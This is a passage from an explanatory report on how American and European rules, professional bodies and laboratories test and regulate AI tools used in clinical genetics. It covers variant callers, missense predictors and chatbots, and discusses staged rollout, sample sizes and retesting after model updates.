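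Every requirement in the table concerns analytical validity. CLIA does not require a laboratory to prove clinical validity, which is what a missense predictor affects. A laboratory could therefore meet every requirement while using a predictor that is uninformative (a likelihood ratio of 1) for one of the genes it tests.

Many laboratories also seek accreditation from the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which the government accepts in place of its own routine CLIA inspections. Under CAP's inspection checklists, which go further than CLIA, laboratories that sequence DNA must validate their bioinformatics pipeline (the programs that turn raw reads into results) and check it again after changes. In 2018, the Association for Molecular Pathology and CAP published 17 joint recommendations for validating these pipelines, mainly about detecting variants correctly.

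A newer CAP requirement could cover a predictor more directly. Newitt (2026), in *2025 checklist*, reports that the December 2025 edition requires a prospective process for identifying, controlling and monitoring risks throughout the laboratory. CAP wants laboratories to begin developing this process when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow. A laboratory that treated a new predictor as such a change could list an unannounced software update, or a gene on which the predictor performs poorly, as a risk and choose a stress test to control it. The requirement as Newitt describes it is general, so the laboratory would have to identify those risks itself.

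On 10 February 2026, ADLM (2026), an American association for laboratory medicine professionals, called on Congress and federal agencies to update CLIA to cover AI explicitly. It also asked them to convene experts to develop consensus validation standards, and warned that algorithms trained on unrepresentative data can worsen disparities.

### FDA guidance on sequencing and decision support

In 2018 the FDA completed two guidance documents on sequencing tests, as Citeline's *FDA Finalizes Guidelines To Promote Next-Gen Sequencing Technology* reports. One covers the design and analytical validation of tests that help diagnose inherited disease, and recommends that developers measure accuracy separately for different types of variant. The other explains how developers can use public variant databases as evidence of clinical validity. Later that year the FDA recognised ClinGen's expert-curated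 classifications as a source of such evidence.

Both documents advise companies and laboratories that submit a test to the FDA. A laboratory that never submits its test can ignore them, although the advice on analytical validation applies equally to its work. A developer who uses the database route to support a predictor also has to watch for circularity in the labels.

Software raises a separate question, because Congress has excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's interpretation. The guidance is not binding. To qualify for the exclusion, software has to meet four criteria:

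1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

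Software that interprets sequencing data fails the first criterion. The FDA counts a genetic sequence as a pattern, and also a variant call format (VCF) file, which lists the variants found in a sample. Filtering the file to leave only disease-associated variants does not change this. The agency's examples show where it draws the line:

| What the software does | FDA's view |
|---|---|
| Analyses sequencing data to find variants or judge their clinical relevance | Device |
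| Reads a VCF file and recommends approved treatments | Device |
| Takes a mutation result that a doctor enters from an FDA-authorised lung cancer test, and lists approved treatments | Not a device, if it meets the fourth criterion |
| Uses family history, earlier mammograms and BRCA1 status from the medical record to suggest that a doctor consider more screening | Not a device, if it meets the fourth criterion |

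These rules classify software by the kind of input it takes, which is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. If a laboratory has wrongly called a BRCA1 variant pathogenic, the software in the last row will pass the error on, yet it is not classed as a device, unlike the software that helped the laboratory make the call.

Laboratory software that reads a patient's VCF file and attaches missense scores fits the first row closely. A website where a geneticist types in one variant is harder to classify. The guidance treats a single, clinically meaningful test result as medical information, but it also treats software that judges the clinical relevance of sequence data as a device. None of its examples covers such a website. The FDA also doesn't explain how the four criteria apply to software that a laboratory writes for its own test, and the court's ruling may limit the agency's authority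 over that software.

Meeting the fourth criterion would produce useful information about robustness, because the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data behind the software, the validation results and any patient groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. The developer of a missense predictor could supply much of this from the ancestry and gene-level tests described earlier. Software that meets the fourth criterion but fails the first is still not exempt.

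### In-house tests in the European Union

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation has applied since May 2022, with longer transition periods for many older products. It covers software as well as kits and instruments. Human genetic tests belong to class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, so a manufacturer that sells one needs an assessment by a notified body.

Article 5(5) exempts health institutions, including hospital laboratories, from that assessment when they make a test for their own use. Unlike an American laboratory after the 2025 ruling, the institution remains within the device regulation. It has to meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements and several further conditions:

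- It may not transfer the test to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale.
- It needs a suitable quality management system, and its laboratory has to comply with ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, or with equivalent national rules.
- It has to publish a declaration about the test and give the authorities information on request.
- It has to review experience from clinical use and correct any problems.
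- From 31 December 2030, under amendments made in 2024, it also has to justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance.

The last condition could eventually favour commercial variant-calling and interpretation products. A hospital that wanted to keep its own pipeline would have to show, for instance, that the available product performs poorly on its patients' variants, and a stress test could provide that evidence.

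An in-house test that qualifies for the exemption needs no outside assessment, so it also does not become high-risk under the AI Act's product rules. When the high-risk duties begin for medical devices in August 2028, the Act's robustness requirement will apply to a class C product with an AI variant caller, but generally not to the same kind of caller in a hospital's own test.

A laboratory that uses software labelled for research to diagnose patients is still subject to the device regulation and becomes responsible for the resulting in-house test.

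### What the professional bodies ask

Professional rules cover the interpretation step, which CLIA largely leaves open. The 2015 ACMG/AMP standard defines when a laboratory may count a prediction as evidence, and ClinGen's thresholds set how much weight it carries. These rules do not have the force of law. Mighton and colleagues, for example, describe their ACMG statement on uncertain variants as primarily an educational resource for laboratory geneticists.

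ACMG has been slower to address AI as a separate subject. Its February 2026 list of documents in preparation included the revised classification standard but no statement on AI. The plans for the revised standard include recommending which variants suit different clinical uses, such as diagnosis and the screening of healthy people, and considering updates from ClinGen every six months. Regular updates would help with predictors, because new models appear much more often than new editions of the standard.

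The pilot tested whether laboratories apply the draft standard consistently. Biesecker and colleagues report that, for 28 of the 30 variants, more than 90% of classifications agreed when grouped as pathogenic, uncertain or benign. They expected a third pilot, open to all laboratories, to start in March 2026. In a copy of its calculator page from June, ClinGen still described the standard as a draft. Agreement between laboratories matters to patients, who should get the same answer from the same evidence. But it does not show that the evidence is correct, since laboratories that all use the same wrong score will agree on the wrong class.

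Other professional statements focus on who makes the decision. According to CAP Today's *Pathology and AI* (2026), CAP told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 3 February 2026: "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses." The National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC, 2026) considers it essential that its members guide the introduction of AI into genomic medicine and keep care centred on the person.

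Human review protects patients only if the reviewer can recognise an error. A geneticist needs test results for a specific gene to know that a predictor is unreliable there. Neither CAP's remark nor the counselors' position specifies who should produce those results.

### A variant caller sold by a company

In the United States, the FDA considers an AI variant caller sold for diagnosing inherited disease to be a device, so the company selling it must meet the device requirements for that type of product. The company would test the caller on reference samples and on data with realistic changes, such as lower sequencing depth. A laboratory that buys an FDA-cleared version and uses it as instructed verifies the company's performance figures on its own equipment.

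The laboratory has more work to do if it uses the caller outside its intended conditions. For example, if the FDA cleared the caller for one type of sequencing machine and the laboratory uses it with another, CLIA treats this as a modified test, and the laboratory has to establish accuracy, sensitivity and specificity itself. The rule matches the technical risk well, given how much results differed between machines in the precisionFDA challenge.

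The company could also label the caller "For Research Use Only". It would then have to state that the software is not for diagnostic procedures, and could not promote it for that use. A laboratory might still build the caller into a laboratory-developed test, but it would then be fully responsible for establishing the test's performance. Two laboratories could therefore run nearly identical code, with one relying on a manufacturer's reviewed evidence and the other only on its own.

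In the EU, a company needs a notified body's assessment before it can sell a variant caller for diagnosis. From August 2028, it must also meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A hospital that instead uses a research-only caller for diagnosis must validate it under the EU's conditions for in-house devices.

### A free missense score used in-house

The second case is a university laboratory that downloads a table of missense scores and applies ClinGen's thresholds. The model's developers have no regulatory duty to test it for this use if they offer it only for research. They may also prohibit clinical use, as Google DeepMind does for AlphaGenome's output. ClinGen's researchers tested several predictors on clinical variants, but no law required them to.

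Under CLIA, an American laboratory is accountable for its test as a whole. It must show that the test detects variants correctly, and its director is responsible for the quality of the reports. No specific CLIA provision requires the director to measure the predictor's likelihood ratio for each gene, compare ancestry groups or repeat the calibration for a new version. An inspector could find the laboratory compliant even if nobody had checked the predictor on the genes in its panel.

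The European laboratory has a clearer duty because the regulation's requirements cover both the clinical and analytical performance of an in-house test. The laboratory still has to decide which stress tests are enough to meet those requirements.

If a software company sells a program that uses the free scores to flag damaging variants in patients' VCF files, the program would be a device under the FDA's interpretation, even though anyone can download the same scores. The seller would then be responsible for testing the product, including whether it matches each variant to the right score. If a laboratory uses the downloaded scores directly, the patient's report may show the same score, but no manufacturer is responsible for it.

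### A chatbot consulted by a geneticist

In the third case, a geneticist asks a general chatbot whether published evidence supports a variant's role in disease. A product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a company that sells a chatbot for general use, without promoting it for diagnosis, does not have to test it on variant classification. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, in force since August 2025, require documentation and, for the most capable models, risk evaluation, but they do not require a test of accuracy in genetics.

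A company selling doctors a chatbot for diagnosis would have to consider the FDA's four criteria. In one FDA example, software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, for a professional to review and finalise, can fall outside active device oversight if it meets the other criteria. The same chatbot would fail the first criterion if it also analysed the patient's VCF file. One system could easily do both, as DeepRare already accepts symptoms and sequencing results.

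The fourth criterion is also hard for a chatbot to meet, because the chatbot would have to identify the sources and patient information behind its recommendation in a way that the geneticist could check. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A fluent summary with a plausible but irrelevant citation could mislead a geneticist who has no time to open the paper.

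The FDA left further questions open in its August 2026 discussion paper. Mondaq (2026) reports that the agency asks whether advice such as "talk to your doctor" should lower a product's risk rating, and notes that a conversation can drift from general information to advice about one patient. A geneticist's conversation with a model could drift in the same way, from what a gene does to how to classify a particular patient's variant.

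For now, the geneticist and the laboratory that issues the report are responsible for checking the chatbot's answers. If the geneticist only uses the chatbot to find papers, reading those papers is enough to check the individual answer, though it will not reveal papers the chatbot missed. If the laboratory makes the chatbot a regular step in classification, that is a new workflow, which CAP's risk requirement is meant to cover. The laboratory would then have to test the chatbot on past cases with known answers, including reworded questions, and repeat the test when the company changes the model. Mondaq suggests that device makers who depend on another company's model may need contracts that guarantee notice of such changes. A geneticist with an ordinary chatbot subscription may get no notice.

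## Whether passing should be a condition of clinical use

In *SafeGenes*, Zhan and Moore point out that medical instruments have to pass safety tests, and conclude that genomic models "must be stress-tested for reliability before clinical use". They do not say what score a model would need, or what should happen to one that does badly. They could mean only that developers must run stress tests and publish the results, or that laboratories may not use a model that fails. The second requirement is much stronger and harder to justify.

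Zhan and Moore do not spell out an argument for the stronger version, which assumes that someone can foresee the failures, that the tests can detect them, and that finding a failure after release is worse than finding it before.

### How well the assumptions hold

Testers can foresee many failures of variant effect predictors because researchers have already documented them. For example, genome-wide REVEL thresholds do not suit MSH2. A tester can also obtain every score that a missense predictor will ever give, but cannot obtain every answer that a chatbot could give.

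It is harder to foresee how people will use a model. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. The most common problem, reported for 12 of the recalled devices, was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected. A genomic equivalent would be an analyst reading ESM1b's scale the wrong way round. Stress-testing only the model would not reveal that risk.

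The second assumption is only partly true. A test of ancestry groups or transcripts detects the failure it was designed for, but a model can pass it and still fail in other ways. A test can also raise a false alarm. A laboratory that rejected a model for failing the soft-prompt test in *SafeGenes*, which uses inputs that no patient's DNA could reproduce, might lose a useful tool for no benefit.

The third assumption is plausible in genomics. If a laboratory discovers a faulty threshold after two years of use, it has to find every affected report, reclassify the variants and contact the families, some of whom may already have made decisions about surgery. The developers of a free table of missense scores may not know which laboratories use it, so they may be unable to issue a recall as a device manufacturer can. But testing before release is also a burden, for good models as well as bad ones.

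### Recalls of AI devices

Device recalls give some indirect evidence about early testing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall database. Nearly all had entered the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require prospective testing on people.

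Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Manufacturers began 43.4% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) compared with devices that reported it, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

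Ren and colleagues found a similar difference in the raw figures:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference was less certain once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. Devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference. They still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. Hardware had a clearer effect. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of standalone software products, the category closest to a missense predictor.

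The two studies drew on the same FDA list, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Another paper, *PROACTIVE-AI*, found that the number of patients in a device's clinical trials was the best predictor of a recall, but it used the data that Lee and colleagues had collected.

These studies support asking for some clinical evidence before release. They provide much less evidence about robustness tests, because they recorded whether a manufacturer had reported a clinical study, not whether the device had passed a stress test. A recall also does not mean that a patient was harmed, and a manufacturer that looks harder for faults may recall more devices. *SafeGenes*, GenoArmory and PathoROB measured robustness on stored data but did not follow patients. So none of these studies can show that a model with a better robustness score leads to fewer wrong diagnoses.

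### Delay, expert review and arbitrary limits

Requiring a test can leave patients undiagnosed for longer. Suppose a new predictor would let one laboratory make 40 more diagnoses a year, but the laboratory first tests it for six months without using its results (the figures are invented). About 20 diagnoses would be delayed, by three months on average if the laboratory reopens those cases as soon as the predictor passes.

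Suppose also that one in four new predictors has a fault that would cause four wrong classifications a year for five years, and that the test would catch it. On average, the test then prevents 0.25 × 4 × 5 = 5 wrong classifications. The laboratory has to weigh these 5 lasting errors against 20 three-month delays. The delay could be worse for critically ill newborns, so the laboratory might let a specialist consult the untested predictor for them when there is no other lead.

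The delay also matters less when a laboratory already has a calibrated tool. Bergquist and colleagues found that newer missense predictors were at best a modest improvement on the four that ClinGen recommended, so patients would lose little while a laboratory tested a newer one. They could lose more if testing delayed a model for noncoding variants, which missense predictors cannot score.

Another objection is that specialists and other evidence will catch a predictor's errors. They catch many, but a single point can still decide a variant's class, as it did for p.Ala237Glu.

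A model can also mislead its reviewers. El Arab and colleagues describe a radiology study in which a language model improved doctors' average performance on brain scans but led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones. Expert review is still a good reason to accept a higher error rate from the predictor if the laboratory has measured how often review catches the errors.

Critics can also say that any pass mark would be arbitrary. In its comments on the FDA's discussion paper, dated 19 October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns against abrupt lines between categories, because a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a device could greatly change its regulatory burden. It fears that manufacturers would design devices to suit those lines instead of to address the risks.

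Every numerical limit has this problem to some degree. The 15% limit for glucose meters is also a choice, and a meter with a 16% error is hardly more dangerous than one with a 14% error. A laboratory can withhold evidence codes only in the genes that fail, as in the cardiac panel. A pass mark applied to each gene is easier to defend than one applied to the whole model, because a mistake in setting it affects fewer patients.

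### Monitoring after release

The FDA asks in its discussion paper whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices in return for more monitoring once they are on sale. As Crowell & Moring explain, the agency doubts that testing before release can fully assess a device whose outputs vary and whose underlying model may change. Monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for declining performance.

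Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, strongly favours exchanging studies before release for monitoring afterwards. It argues that such a study covers one version of a model and one group of patients, and that a company has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring continues after the model and the patients have changed, and it can find failures that nobody predicted.

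Other parts of the industry have been less keen on new monitoring rules. When the FDA consulted on real-world performance in 2025, AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, told it that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could undermine safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. AdvaMed wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality-system rules. It was answering an earlier, broader question, so it was not rejecting the 2026 proposal, but its comments show a difficulty with that proposal. If companies get lighter testing before release and only have to do the monitoring they already do, patients take on more risk without any added protection in return.

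The FDA has suggested such exchanges before. Lenz notes that its guidance already lets companies settle some questions about a device's effectiveness with data collected after release, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to agree to this. It is now trying something similar in a small pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent.

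Monitoring would be a poor substitute for testing a missense predictor, mainly because a laboratory learns the correct answer late or never, and it cannot check a score against a classification that relied on that score. Kim and colleagues (2025), whose study El Arab and colleagues reviewed, found a related problem in other clinical models. A successful model can appear to get worse because staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted.

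Faulty devices can also be missing from official problem reports. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found no matching report for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

Monitoring works better for faults that a laboratory can detect without knowing the correct diagnosis. Within days, the laboratory can see that a predictor has stopped returning scores for some genes, or that the share of variants with PP3 has doubled. It should track calibration as well as ranking. In another study from the same review, Chi and colleagues (2022) showed that a model's calibration can deteriorate while its ability to rank patients stays fairly stable.

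### A gate in three stages

A laboratory can introduce a predictor in stages and stop at any of them, so it does not have to choose between full approval and no use. The table gives one possible design, which no professional body has endorsed.

| Stage | What the laboratory does | Reason to stop or restrict use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective tests | Scores variants of known class, by gene, ancestry group and type of input change | The predictor misses a pass mark |
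| Silent running | Scores every new case, but analysts see only the current predictor's results | Scores are missing, or more evidence codes change than the first stage suggested |
| Supervised use | Shows the scores to analysts, and a second specialist reviews every variant whose class depends on them | The second specialist repeatedly overrules the predictor in the same gene or region |

Silent running, or a silent trial, is what the FDA's paper calls shadow deployment. As an invented example, suppose the laboratory scores 900 missense variants this way in six months. The new predictor gives a different code from the current one for 90 of them, which would change the final class of 15. Experts then review those 15 without knowing which predictor favoured which class, and the laboratory seeks family studies or assays for the ones they cannot settle. The trial would also reveal practical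 faults, such as a program that looks up the score on the wrong transcript.

Silent trials in other branches of medicine have had mixed results, according to El Arab and colleagues. Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, before clinicians could see its predictions, and it performed markedly worse than in earlier tests. Schinkel and colleagues (2023) hid the output of a model that predicts blood culture results from clinicians and found that its performance remained stable. They also tracked how often cultures were positive or contaminated, how many patients the hospital admitted and how the mix of patients changed.

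For the third stage, El Arab and colleagues describe a system for assessing skin lesions. Consultants gave second readings when it was introduced. The team also looked for patients who came back after the system had missed something, investigated the causes and compared software versions.

These examples show that silent trials can find problems that earlier tests missed, but they don't show how long a trial should last or what result should count as a pass. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance on silent trials of AI in healthcare. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when such a trial would provide reliable enough evidence.

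### What a test with no failures proves

A pass mark has to take sample size into account. If a predictor's true failure rate is p and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so:

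highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed by the 3/n rule | Exact number |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 59 |
| 1% | 300 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 |

One failure raises the number of cases needed to rule out a rate of 1% from 299 to 473.

A rule of zero failures would also reject many good predictors. A predictor with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. The laboratory could reject fewer good predictors by allowing a few failures, but it would then need data on even more variants.

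Few genes have 300 suitable variants. A tester needs pathogenic variants to measure how often a predictor wrongly gives BP4, and benign variants to measure how often it wrongly gives PP3. Passi and colleagues noted that only about 4% of genes in ClinVar have more than five labelled variants of each kind. Many diseases are so rare that a laboratory sees a given variant in only one family, which is often too little evidence to classify it. Removing leaked variants and those with circular labels leaves even fewer.

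The remaining variants may not be independent either. Variants at the same position in a protein tend to get similar scores, so 300 variants at 50 positions provide less evidence than 300 at separate positions.

Pooling genes makes the total number of variants easier to reach but weakens the conclusion about each gene. If 10 variants from each of 30 genes are tested with no failures, the average failure rate across that mixture is probably below 1%. For any one gene, ten results without a failure rule out only rates above about 26%. A silent trial has the same limit. The cardiac laboratory in the earlier example would see about 100 pathogenic missense variants in six months, so even a trial with no failures could rule out only failure rates above about 3% for the panel as a whole.

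A rule that required 300 cases per gene would prevent laboratories from using predictors for most genes, including many in which they work well. A more practical rule would base the number of points a prediction can contribute on the evidence available for that gene. Where data are scarce, the laboratory could use thresholds for groups of similar genes or protein domains and cap the prediction at one point to limit the harm from a wrong threshold.

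### Testing a changed model again

A foundation model can change while the tools built on it stay the same. Farooq and colleagues note that genomic applications built on a sequence model inherit what it has learned, including its biases. If a laboratory trained a small classifier on Evo 2's output, for example, a new version of Evo 2 would give that classifier different numbers for the same DNA.

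How much a laboratory has to repeat should depend on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New software around an unchanged table of scores | A comparison of all the scores, and nothing more if they match |
| New thresholds for the same scores | The likelihood ratios for each score interval and gene |
| A small classifier retrained on the same foundation model | All retrospective tests, then a short silent trial |
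| A new version of the foundation model | All three stages |

A laboratory that uses a model over the internet may not know when the model has changed. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly test would be enough to detect an unannounced change by the model's supplier. The agency's 2026 paper leaves open how device makers should handle such changes.

The 3/n rule is more useful here, because checking for a change does not require knowing the correct answers. The laboratory could store the evidence codes of 3,000 randomly chosen missense variants and score the variants again each night. If no code changes, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all missense variants have changed code. That could still mean up to 71,000 of the 71 million possible variants, so a laboratory with access to the full table should compare every score. A chatbot's answers vary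 even when the system has not changed, so the nightly test would have to look for more variation than usual.

Advance notice from the supplier would be better. The FDA is considering a voluntary file in which a foundation model's developer would confidentially give the agency technical details. Innolitics reports that these could include commitments to announce updates. The company selling the device would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

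### Who should run the tests

Developers know their models best, and only they can retrain several copies to test for underspecification. But they also benefit when a model passes. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a predictor, each on a fresh set of 299 variants, and each version has a true failure rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing with no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. If the developer reports only that version, the result looks much stronger than it is.

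An outside tester can prevent this by keeping the variants secret and recording every attempt. The FDA is considering such a role for third parties, who might also serve as expert judges of a device's answers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants industry and standards bodies to help the FDA develop the evaluation standards. Manufacturers have practical knowledge to contribute, but they should not choose the hidden variants for their own products.

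No outside tester can check how a predictor performs on one laboratory's patients and software, so each laboratory would have to run its own silent trial. El Arab and colleagues report that hospitals differ widely in how they evaluate and monitor AI, and list staffing, contracts and access to linked data among the obstacles. A small laboratory may lack the staff or cases for a useful trial. Several small laboratories could pool their results if they used the same version of the predictor and recorded evidence in the same way.

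A central body could run the retrospective tests once, and laboratories would only need to add local tests. ClinGen already does some of this work when it calibrates predictors. In the United States, a requirement to pass would probably have to come from professional standards or accreditation, since the FDA does not review laboratory-developed tests. Whoever imposed it would also have to find money to test free research predictors, because their developers may have no product to sell and no reason to pay.
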